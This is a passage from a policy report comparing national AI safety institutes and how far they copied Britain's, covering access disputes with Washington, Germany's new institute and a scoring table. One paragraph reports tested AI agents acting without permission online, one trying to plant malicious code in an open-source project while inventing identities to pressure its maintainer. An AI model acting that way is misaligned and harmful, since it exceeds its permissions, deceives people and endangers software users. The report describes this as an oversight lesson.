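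On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) included no explanation from the White House or the companies. The change came two days after Trump's new AI task force told developers to report security incidents, so it may have been part of a wider shift towards oversight. British diplomacy may also have helped, since the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met Trump in New York on the day of the September releases.

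Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the first report and the reversal. The interruption was longer than that, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico heard of the request. The timing matters more than the length. The institute could test Opus 5.5 in November, but its findings would come too late to delay the launch or change what the first users received.

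#### What voluntary access turned out to depend on

Britain had now met the same obstacle as Singapore, interference from a developer's own government. Anthropic had worked with British testers for years and was a partner of the British government, yet it seems to have complied with the American request at once. Refusing would have been strange, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models a few months earlier.

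The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes did not help either, because the request came from the White House, while Britain's good relations were with CAISI, the American body that had the least say.

A British law would solve part of the problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could let the institute compel access. Parliament could, for instance, bar a company from selling a model in Britain until the institute had examined it. But it could not make an American company break an American export order, and the company could launch elsewhere first, as with the EU's AI Act. Legal powers are most useful when a company is reluctant to give access but its government doesn't object, as was the case in 2024 but not in September 2026.

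Britain's best protection may be that its testers are useful. Developers get a free inspection by people who find serious flaws, and Washington gets a safer product without paying for a larger CAISI. Both therefore have a reason to restore access after an interruption, although there is no direct evidence that this persuaded anyone in October. An institute that copied the British design but had not yet found any flaws would lack this advantage. The events of 2026 showed Singapore and Canada that early access depends on the approval of both the developer and Washington, and that even the most experienced foreign tester can lose it overnight.

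### A British role beyond testing before release

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should keep its testing but rely on it less. They want it to support Britain's "AI assurance" industry, the private firms that check AI systems for customers. These firms need common tools, and the institute already has one, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that with steady government support, Inspect could become the industry's standard software, so new firms would not need to build their own.

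The institute could also help create customers. For security reasons, some users, such as power grid operators, may want British firms to check their AI systems. Under the proposal, the institute would help set the requirements for this work, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. The institute would still not certify anything itself, a position it has held since 2023. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but this optimistic figure depends on the right policies and on growth from about £1 billion.

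Another proposal is long-term research that does not require early access to models. One subject is verification, which could let governments check what AI developers are doing without relying on their word. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, which the July incident made a practical problem for the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest working with ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers, but that argument is weaker since 2025, when many observers thought Britain had renamed its institute to please the United States.

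These ideas would make the institute less vulnerable to a decision in Washington and more like its followers in Singapore and Canada. But the institute might lose the chance to offer specialists work on models that nobody outside the companies has seen, which is part of what attracts them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise the danger of overstretching the technical staff, and advise the institute not to take on jobs such as funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. Supporting an industry would also require ministers to widen a mandate they had narrowed in the name of security less than two years earlier.

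## Later institutes in France, India, China, Australia and Germany

The American request to withhold models from British testers came too late to affect any of the governments that founded institutes in 2025 and 2026. But those governments had much more evidence than the first adopters. By January 2025 officials could read two joint British and American reports on tests of unreleased models. By the summer of 2026 they could also see developers crediting British testers with finding particular flaws. If governments learn from results, the effect should be visible in the later institutes.

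France, India and China are a poor test because all three acted within two weeks of one another, just before or during the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit deadline explains this timing better than any new evidence does.

### France's four existing bodies

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, known as INESIA, on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted the summit. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. It brings together four organisations (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*): the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit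 that gives regulators technical help.

The government asked INESIA to analyse risks to national security, evaluate models' performance and reliability, and support the application of AI regulation. The last task clearly departs from the British design, which kept the institute away from regulation. It suits France, where the EU's AI Act already applied and there was a need for ways to check compliance.

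In May 2024, Inria and LNE had announced a joint programme for evaluating AI, so INESIA, like Singapore's institute, was partly a new label for existing work. The arrangement was quick and cheap, and it gave France testers with long experience of measurement. Its weakness is that the testers work for organisations with other priorities, and the French design did not provide for a dedicated research team like the one Britain had hired.

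### India's distributed institute

In October 2024, India's technology ministry consulted companies, academics and civil society groups about setting up an institute. No government had yet published a pre-release test of a named model. Supporters wanted a technical body that could work with the other institutes and give India a say in setting standards. Sceptics doubted that the British model suited a country with few frontier developers, where people were more likely to suffer from deepfakes, biased systems or models that worked badly in Indian languages.

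The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It has a "hub and spoke" structure, in which a small centre coordinates research at universities and other partner organisations. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also pays for computing power and helps develop Indian models. The ministry wanted research that used Indian data and took account of the country's social and linguistic diversity.

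India therefore adopted the British institute's name and non-regulatory form, but not its central activity of testing frontier models before release. India's institute most closely resembles Canada's, which also pays researchers who stay at their existing institutions. The consultation is some evidence that officials compared designs before choosing one, but they mostly heard about India's needs rather than how the British institute had performed.

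### China's counterpart abroad

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025 at an event connected with the Paris summit. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and a research academy under the industry ministry. It presents itself to foreigners as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. In Chinese it is called a network, and development comes before safety in the name, so the English name is closer to what people in London or San Francisco would expect.

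Observers disagree about whether China's body counts as an AI safety institute. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, lists China among nine countries that have already built an institute. Wählisch, a scholar of international relations at the University of Birmingham, leaves China out of a similar list and includes India, which Bitkom omits, and neither explains the choice.

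There is a case for counting the association as an AI safety institute, since several of its members do serious research on evaluating models and foreign governments need someone in China to talk to about it. However, it began as a loose grouping, without a laboratory or a large testing staff of its own. China also had less need for voluntary testing, because since 2023 its internet regulator has required many companies to complete a security assessment and register their generative AI services before offering them to the public. These checks mostly cover what a model may say, including about politics, so they don't replace tests of cyber or biological capabilities. Still, they meant the state already had a way to make developers cooperate. It lacked a body that looked familiar to foreign institutes, and the association seems to have been designed mainly to fill that gap, which makes it a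 fairly practical kind of emulation.

### Australia's delayed promise

Australia joined the network before it had an institute. In November 2025 the government announced one, to open in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with funding of about A$30 million. Its job is to monitor and test advanced AI, share what it finds with other agencies, and advise ministers where existing laws fall short. Its remit covers harm to people who use AI as well as dangers in the models themselves, which makes it wider than the British institute's remit had become by then.

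A week later, in its National AI Plan, the Australian government moved away from an earlier proposal for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI and chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators. Sunak's government had been in a similar position in 2023, so the resemblance to Britain may be due as much to similar politics as to copying.

Australia reversed the usual order by testing models before it founded an institute. Its researchers had run tests in both of the network's 2025 exercises, so the government already knew something about what the work involved. Officials could have learned from the exercises which skills they needed, but not much about the value of testing models before release, since the joint tests used no unreleased models.

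### Germany after Mythos

Germany also signed the Seoul statement but did not decide to have an institute until more than two years later. Domestic supporters of the idea included KIRA, a German centre that studies the risks of AI, which registered its campaign in March 2025. In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, KIRA calls for an independent scientific institute on the international model, without regulatory powers.

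Much of the early argument for a German institute was about keeping up with other countries. "Other major AI nations are one step ahead of us," said Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. Krüger wanted an institute that would follow the technology and continuously advise the government. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI, similarly described Germany as one of the few major AI nations without one. These statements contain little about what the other countries had gained from their institutes.

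Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 gave advocates of a German institute a better argument. Germans began to debate whether attackers could use such a model against the country's financial system, but the government initially had no access to the model and could not check for itself. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had led the government's work on AI security, was in contact with Anthropic, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). According to CERTAIN, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. The Lobbyregister (2026) records that the AI industry association KI Bundesverband wrote to ministries and members of parliament on 7 May to ask for a German institute, citing the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

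Unlike the first countries to copy Britain, Germany could cite a result, because Britain had tested Mythos, the model that everyone was worried about, and Germany had not. But founding an institute would not by itself get Germany access, as Singapore's experience shows. The inference from Mythos rested on a single vivid case, as did the one that Latin American governments drew from Chile's pension reform.

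Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, approved the institute on 8 June 2026. The council wanted it to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. That report and dpa's both describe the institute as modelled on the British one. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted leading experts who could quickly test a model like Mythos and advise the government on it.

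The EU already had the AI Office, which was a reasonable objection to creating a German institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, answer that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the European market as a whole, so the AI Office could do its job properly without assessing Germany's particular exposure. Until Germany can make that assessment itself, they point out, it depends on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

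### A specialist laboratory or a wider public institute

Bitkom argued for an institute that would only research frontier models and report on them to the government. It would cover offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. The institute would test models, study safeguards, and write regular assessments for the chancellery, the security council and the main ministries. It would not deal with employment, consumer protection, data protection or AI ethics, which Bitkom said other bodies already handled competently.

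Bitkom gave two main reasons for this narrow focus. An institute with a few clear tasks is harder for politicians to use for other purposes, and it can build the technical reputation that attracts good researchers. Bitkom thinks reputation also helps with access, and that developers let the British institute see unreleased models because they benefit from its competence. It cites the institute's papers at leading AI conferences and a study in the journal *Science*.

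By Wählisch's account, researchers at DFKI wanted to extend the remit to privacy, ethics and human oversight, and to the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. CERTAIN describes a detailed concept for a German institute, developed by Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the security research centre CISPA. Baum said the institute should be "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, frontier developers, German industry, science and the authorities, because another separate centre would further fragment the field. The concept's guiding idea was to enable the use of AI rather than slow it down.

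Both sides had interests at stake. Bitkom's members include nearly all the big international technology companies, which would rather be tested by a research partner than by a body that also judges hiring software. The DFKI researchers and their partners work at the sort of institutions that a "roof" would cover. Bitkom is probably right that one small team cannot excel at both biological weapons and workplace discrimination, and the British institute's decision to narrow its own focus in 2025 supports that view. But Bitkom assumes that the agencies responsible for employment or data protection can judge advanced AI systems without help. If they can't, they will need outside expertise, and a narrow institute would be free to refuse to provide it.

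The government has not fully adopted either proposal so far. It began with security, as Bitkom wanted. Pralle and colleagues report that the digital ministry plans to expand the institute's subjects and capacity in a second phase. The institute is also meant to study AI's opportunities for Germany as well as its risks, and to share security findings with business and civil society. This plan is broader than Bitkom's, but closer to the original remit of Britain's 2023 taskforce than to what DFKI asked for.

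It is also unclear which models the institute will examine. Pralle and colleagues would not limit it to the general-purpose models that the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. A model trained on genomes, for example, could help someone design a dangerous pathogen even though it is not general-purpose. But they also warn against a definition so broad that the institute loses its focus.

### A non-regulator made from two regulators

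Germany's institute started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026, without a ceremony or photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" body, staffed by people at two existing agencies. According to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the BSI covers security, mainly cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers safety more broadly. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for it.

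The government said the institute would not regulate, which is the British position, but both of its hosts do. The BSI enforces rules on information security, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) coordinates German enforcement of the AI Act and supervises AI in products that no other authority previously covered.

Pralle and colleagues explain why this could put developers off. If a company voluntarily lets the institute test an unreleased model and the testers find something that might break the AI Act, the Bundesnetzagentur could use that finding to ask the European Commission to exercise its powers against the company. A cautious company would therefore decline the test. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold anything about a particular developer. A separate institute could do this, but it is hard to see how it could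 work in the first phase, when the agencies' own staff make up the institute.

Germany appears to have chosen this structure for domestic reasons. In a March speech to parliament on its plans for enforcing the AI Act, the digital ministry had said that it would avoid duplicate structures and was deliberately not creating a new AI "super-authority" (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 30-1*, 2026). Starting the institute inside existing agencies fits that approach, and it allowed work to begin within weeks of the council's decision. By early August, a ministry spokesperson described the core as operational.

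Germany already had an Institute for AI Safety and Security at DLR, the German aerospace centre. In 2025 it was working with Japan's safety institute to connect its own software for checking data quality with Japanese evaluation tools, according to DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025). Germany could have designated this institute as its national one, as Singapore had designated its Digital Trust Centre. It chose its cybersecurity agency and a regulator instead, which suggests that it wanted advice on security more than it wanted the label.

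### Paying for specialists

The German debate paid close attention to how Britain had hired people for its institute, which the founding paper of 2023 had barely mentioned. Bitkom wanted the government to start by hiring a technical director of international standing, who would then recruit the rest of the founding team. It noted that the British taskforce had attracted leading researchers within eleven weeks, with personal help from the prime minister, and that the institute now employed more than 250 people. It asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, roughly the British level. The government would release the money in stages, and only as it hired top people, so Germany could not end up with a well-funded institute without staff able to test models.

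German law makes such hiring difficult because a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom proposed a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the state, with a statutory exemption from the rule.

Pralle and colleagues work this idea out in detail, using the example of SPRIND, a federal company that funds high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to pay more. It can also carry over 30% of its annual federal funding from one year to the next and move that money between projects within its approved purposes. This flexibility would be useful to an institute whose research priorities can change in a few months. The government would keep control as the only shareholder, with the right to appoint the director, issue instructions and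 demand information.

As Pralle and colleagues point out, none of these freedoms comes automatically with a GmbH. Parliament would have to grant them, and a public agency might be able to get similar ones. British officials solved the same problem with temporary contracts and exemptions from open competition. The German proposals therefore borrow the purpose of the British arrangements and look for a German way to achieve it. They are some of the better evidence of learning from Britain among the later institutes, but they show only what lobbyists and legal scholars learned. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet say what legal form the institute would take, and the question was still open in the autumn. The launch announcement also gave no budget or number of posts, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an unsigned report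 on a company website.

### Lessons from abroad and the German decisions so far

Wählisch published a set of lessons for Germany on 3 September 2026, three days after the launch. Most of them concern the older institutes' weaknesses, so they are useful for checking how much Germany had learned from those weaknesses as well as from the institutes' successes.

| Wählisch's advice | Position in autumn 2026 |
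|---|---|
| Keep dangerous tests under control, with limits on internet access, constant monitoring and independent review of incidents | Not part of the announced design |
| Decide who must act when testers find a serious threat | The institute cannot regulate; it will advise the government and pass findings to business and civil society |
| Protect the institute from changes of government, with stable funding and freedom to publish | Legal form open, no budget announced |
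| Give it a job that other agencies do not already do | Partly settled: it is to complement enforcement of the AI Act, but its long-term scope is open |
| Measure what changed because of its work | Not part of the announced design |

In July, the British institute disclosed that agents it was testing had acted without permission on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not been watching it. A new institute with less experience would be more likely to make such a mistake, so the German one needs rules on internet access and monitoring before it tests its first agent.

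The second may be the hardest to follow. Wählisch wants a formal route from a finding to an authority that can demand a correction, so that the institute's research is not ignored. Pralle and colleagues want the institute kept well apart from those authorities, so that developers will trust it. Germany could partly reconcile the two by agreeing in advance on thresholds for reporting findings. Developers would then know that testers would keep ordinary weaknesses confidential but report evidence of an imminent attack on a power grid to the authorities.

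Wählisch described Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken as still competing to host the institute. The government had already chosen Berlin on 31 August, but only for the first phase, so the cities may compete again. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase as well, because the institute will advise ministries at short notice, sometimes using classified material. Saarland, which had offered to pay the rent for a time, intends to try again for Saarbrücken. Germany has a long and respectable tradition of spreading federal institutions around the country, but that tradition is unrelated to testing AI.

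To measure its impact, Wählisch proposes that the German institute record whether a test led a company to alter a model, helped an authority prevent an incident, or improved the defences of critical infrastructure. Where the details must stay secret, it would publish totals and anonymised cases. No earlier government had given this information to the countries that followed it, so German officials had to judge the British institute from its reputation, its publications and what developers chose to disclose about its findings.

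## How closely the institutes resemble the British one in late 2026

By late 2026 most of the older institutes had been running for at least two years, long enough to compare their work as well as their names and remits. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. An institute can copy the British one on paper without doing the same work, so this comparison treats form and practice separately. It covers the institutes in all of those countries except France, as well as the EU AI Office.

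### Staff and money

| Body | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026); more than 250 in all (2026) | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| United States | Unknown | $10–11 million for fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore | Unknown | S$50 million for the host centre (2022); remainder unknown |
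| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada | Unknown | C$50 million over five years (April 2024); C$50 million in the national AI strategy (June 2026) |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | €46.5 million to set it up (2024) |

The British figures are the most reliable. In its annual report, DSIT (2026), the science and technology ministry, counted over 100 technical staff at the institute, and the AI minister repeated the figure in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Bitkom's total of more than 250 presumably includes managers, policy officials and support staff. The £240 million averages £60 million a year over four years. The figure for the extra £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spreads that money over the same four years, the average will rise to £90 million.

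The American institute is much smaller than the British one. It has also changed its name again, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Members of Congress put its allocation at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), while NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a base of $11 million. IFP, an American think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million, as Transformer did. These figures may not all cover the same spending.

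NIST asked to raise the $11 million to $27 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. This was the only programme increase in a request that would have cut the agency's total funding by more than half. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the planned total as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment of about $1 million in the increase. Congress was still working on the budget when Gates and Szakal presented the update in June.

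The centre's headcount is unknown. NIST has 93 posts for AI work, some of them outside the centre. The requested increase would pay for 34 new posts at the centre, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Transformer found that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If that comparison used the British total of about 250, the centre had at most about 80 people in mid-2026.

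For the other five bodies, the available figures are mostly old and cover different things. The EU's €46.5 million came from existing budgets, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and had to fund a regulator as well as a team of testers. Much of Canada's money goes to researchers at other organisations. Comparing these sums with Britain's is therefore a poor guide to how much testing each body can do.

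### How the scoring works

The scoring system is this report's own. Each body gets 1 point for a feature that is present, 0.5 for one that is partly present and 0 for one that is absent. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive. It adds no points, but a separate column shows the score each body would have if all its unknown features were present.

The four features of form are a separate named body, a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, no regulatory powers, and membership of the international network. A body counts as separate if it has its own name and remit. It does not have to be legally independent, because the British institute is a directorate of a ministry. The mandate scores a full point if safety is the main purpose and half a point if safety is one of several purposes.

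The four features of practice are an agreement giving access to unreleased models, a published pre-deployment test, in-house technical testing staff, and special hiring or pay terms. The British institute has all eight features of form and practice, so another body's resemblance to it in each category is its points in that category divided by four.

Singapore's institute scores 4 out of 4 on form. It has its own name and remit, although the university centre behind it is older. Safety is its main subject, it has no powers over developers, and it belongs to the network.

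Scoring Singapore's practice takes more judgement. Its 2026 agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic cover access to models but don't yet provide early access, so it gets 0.5. Because it was still seeking early access in 2026, it is very unlikely to have published a pre-deployment test, so it gets 0 for that. Its staff ran models in all three of the network's joint tests, so it gets 1 there. Whether the institute has special hiring or pay terms is unknown, and because it is at a university, it may not need exemptions from civil service rules.

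Singapore's institute resembles the British one fully in form, but in practice it scores 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5 out of 4, or about 38%. If it does have special terms, the practice score rises to 2.5 out of 4, or about 63%.

### The scores

| Body | Named body | Safety mandate | No powers | Network | Form | Access | Published test | Own testers | Hiring or pay | Practice | Practice if every "?" is present |
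|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 (100%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 (100%) | 4 |
| United States | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 (88%) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | ? | 2.5 (63%) | 3.5 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 (100%) | ? | ? | 0.5 | ? | 0.5 (13%) | 3.5 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 (100%) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | ? | 1.5 (38%) | 2.5 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 (100%) | ? | ? | 1 | ? | 1 (25%) | 4 |
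| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 (100%) | ? | 0 | 0.5 | ? | 0.5 (13%) | 2.5 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 (63%) | 0.5 | ? | 1 | ? | 1.5 (38%) | 3.5 |

The American centre gets half a point for its mandate because its official purposes now include innovation and competition as well as security. It gets half a point for publication because it reported on two pre-deployment tests in 2024 but has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its hiring terms are unknown. In its request, NIST budgets the same $143,913 for an AI research scientist as for a programme manager at the equivalent grade, which suggests ordinary pay, but the centre could still have a faster way to recruit.

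The EU AI Office gets half a point for access because it has a legal power rather than an agreement, and that power covers models on the European market but not unreleased ones. It and South Korea each get a full point for testers because both ran their own tests in the joint exercise of July 2025. Japan helped lead the February 2025 exercise but relies partly on borrowed staff. Canada can draw on researchers at the National Research Council, but there is no record of it running models in a joint test. Canada's memorandum with Cohere might cover unreleased models, so its access is marked as unknown.

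As a group, the six bodies other than Britain's resemble it more in form than in practice. Together they have 22 of the 24 possible points for form (92%) and 7.5 of the 24 for practice (31%). The difference is partly due to missing evidence, since half of the 24 practice entries are question marks and none of the form entries are. Governments usually publicise an institute's name and remit more than its contracts with developers or its pay rules. But even if all 12 unknown features were present, the practice score would rise only to 19.5 points (81%), still below the score for form.

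South Korea's institute could match the British one completely, because nothing in its record rules out any of the four practices. Singapore's and Canada's institutes cannot score above 2.5 unless one of their known scores is wrong.

Some British practices have spread much further than others. Together, the six bodies score 5 out of 6 for having their own testers, 2 for access and 0.5 for published pre-deployment tests. The network's joint exercises could spread testing skills, but they couldn't give institutes access to unreleased models.

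The four institutes with full marks for form have together only 3.5 of 16 points for practice, while the American centre and the EU AI Office, which differ most from the British form, have 4 of 8 between them. Both have bargaining power, because most of the leading developers are within the US government's reach and the EU has an AI law. With so few bodies and so many unknowns, this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that bargaining power helps an institute's testing more than closely copying the British design does.

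### Judgements that would change the scores

The American practice score depends on what counts as a published test. It rises to 3 (75%) if the two reports from 2024 are enough, and falls to 2 (50%) if the centre must still be publishing. NIST's targets were for the centre to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 without the extra money, or eight with it, rising to 12 by 2029. There is also some doubt about whether the centre is still a separate body. PBS News reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Taking off half a point for that would lower its form score to 3.

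Singapore's score for practice would drop to 1 point (25%) if only agreements that provide early access counted. It would also lose half a point for form if an existing centre with a new label didn't count as a separate body. Canada would gain half a point if the National Research Council's scientists counted fully as the institute's own.

The EU's form score depends on whether regulatory powers count against the AI Office. Araujo and colleagues included the office among the institutes despite those powers. If that feature is dropped, the office scores 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. Its practice score would rise to 2 if a legal right to examine models counted as much as a voluntary agreement. There is a good case for treating them equally, since a company can end a voluntary agreement whenever it likes.

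New legal powers in Britain could change every form score at once. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. In the same month Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps in the British approach.

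If Parliament passed the clause and ministers gave the new powers to the institute, it would lose one of the four features that define the British model. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada would then match it on three of the four features (75%), and the American centre on 2.5 (63%). The EU AI Office would rise to 3.5 (88%) and become the closest match in form. But the powers might go to another part of government, which would leave the scores unchanged.

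### Limits of the measure

Equal weights are simple, but there is no good reason to think the features matter equally. A team that can test models is surely more important than a seat in the network. Counting the testing team twice would raise Singapore's practice score from 38% to 50% and South Korea's from 25% to 40%. Two of the practice features also overlap. An institute without access to unreleased models cannot run pre-deployment tests, so it loses points twice for one problem.

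The scores for form are high partly because of how the bodies were chosen. All seven belong to the network and have their own names, so those two features don't distinguish them. A government that gave the same work to an unnamed team in an intelligence agency would not be in the table, even if its testers were excellent.

Secrecy affects the practice scores most. The American centre did not list the evaluations it had completed by May 2026, and DSIT gives Britain's total as more than 30 models. Smaller institutes may also have tested models in confidence, or received British results under unpublished agreements. An institute that scores 0 for a published test may therefore still have examined an unreleased model.

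The features also don't measure how permanent an institute is, so one could score 4 out of 4 on practice this year and close the next. Britain has a four-year settlement, and South Korea's institute has a basis in law. The American centre has neither, although Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write it into law.

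A low score is not necessarily a poor result, because the measure records resemblance to Britain and a small country may do better to specialise. Singapore's tests in several languages and Canada's research grants add almost nothing to their scores, yet they fill gaps that the British institute has mostly left to others. Useful testing also doesn't always need early access. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only open models would score badly on access and publication, but it could still warn its government about capabilities that were at the frontier half a year earlier.

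## Whether the record shows imitation or learning

By their scores, the other institutes resemble the British one more in form than in practice. Imitation would produce that gap, but so would a lack of money or a developer's refusal to give access. Evidence on timing, selection, local fit, practice and revision helps narrow down the cause, though it does not all point to the same answer.

### Timing

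Eleven adopters followed Britain, counting the EU and excluding Kenya, whose reasons are unclear. Six had committed before November 2024, when a government first published a pre-release test of a named model. The United States committed in November 2023, Japan in February 2024 and Canada that April. Singapore and the EU took on the role around the Seoul summit in May. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, so its planning must have been well under way before the test was published.

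These six cannot have based their decisions on published results of pre-release testing. The best argument that they learned from Britain is that they saw it succeed in other ways. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that other countries set up similar bodies "partly in recognition of this success", often with British help. But the page they link to is a British announcement of the planned network from May 2024. By then Britain had well-known recruits, good publicity and findings, published the day before, from tests of models already on the market. It had published no findings from pre-release tests. A government could have learned from this how to start an institute and what its tests might cover, but not whether pre-release testing makes anyone safer.

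Governments acting independently would also have adopted institutes early, because ChatGPT reached them all at about the same time. Independent action explains the EU, which began planning its AI regulator in 2021, and much of the American case, since Biden gave NIST work on testing two days before Raimondo announced an institute. Elsewhere, the dates match diplomatic events more closely than any local event. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that news about institutes had come out at both AI summits held by then. France, India and China made similar announcements around the Paris summit in 2025.

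Germany is the main exception, because it approved its institute two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The model was a new danger, and it also showed that Britain could examine something Germany could not. The timing therefore fits an independent response to the danger and learning from Britain about equally well. It fits imitation less well, since the German government had not followed its peers in the two years after Seoul.

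### Selection

Governments mostly copied what was public in the British founding paper: the name, the technical staff, the lack of regulatory powers and the focus on evaluation. The paper left out the special recruitment rules, and there is no sign that the early followers adopted them. Atanasov (2013), in a Bulgarian article on the spread of regulatory agencies, cites an argument by the public administration scholars Christensen and Lægreid that would explain this. They think a standard way of presenting a practice spreads, rather than the practice itself.

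The institutes' lack of powers is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. NIST, the Japanese agency, Singapore's university centre and South Korea's ETRI did not regulate AI developers, so an institute inside any of them would have started without powers. The institutes could also have thought of testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons without a British example. The shared name is better evidence, because institutes working on the same problem did not need the same name. It is the closest parallel here to the mention of the Mexican constitution in Venezuela's blacklist. However, sharing a name also became useful once there was a network to join.

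In a few cases people chose part of the British design because it had worked. The Americans adopted Inspect after they could try it, and the German proposals on pay address the obstacle that British recruiters had met. But the Americans already had an institute by then, and the German proposals came from lobbyists and legal scholars. These cases show learning about how to test and hire, while the separate decision to have an institute at all was based on weaker evidence.

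### Local fit

Most of the institutes suit their countries better than a straight copy would. Singapore tests in several languages, Canada pays academics it already had, and Japan writes guidance for companies. This is evidence against imitation of the whole design, but it is weaker evidence of learning, because most of these governments put the institute in an existing body, and the institute then did what that body was good at. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations suggested that repurposed institutions may benefit from established processes and expertise, and new ones from speed and flexibility.

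Germany's first phase probably fits the learning explanation worst. The institute will depend on developers' goodwill, but it borrows its staff from two regulators. A government that had studied how Britain gets access from developers would have had good reason to avoid this.

### Form and practice

Few of the institutes do much less than they promised. Japan and Canada do little or no pre-release testing, but they never promised much. Singapore wanted early access and could not get it. The American centre kept testing after its official priorities changed. Only China's association seems to have adopted the outward form largely for its own sake, though several of its members do serious research.

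The shortfall in practice therefore mostly reflects what governments promised and what developers would allow. A government that had designed its institute without considering Britain would have met the same obstacles. A government with no prospect of early access had little reason to take the name of a body built around it, which is convincing evidence that the name was imitated. It is much less convincing as evidence that the work was imitated, because most of that work was worth doing under any name.

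### Revision

If other governments were still imitating Britain in 2025, they should have changed their institutes when Britain changed its own. But Singapore, Canada and South Korea kept "safety" in their institutes' names after Britain and the United States dropped it. Inertia may explain some of this, since Canada's institute was only three months old when Britain renamed its own. Still, keeping the word suggests that these governments were not simply copying Britain.

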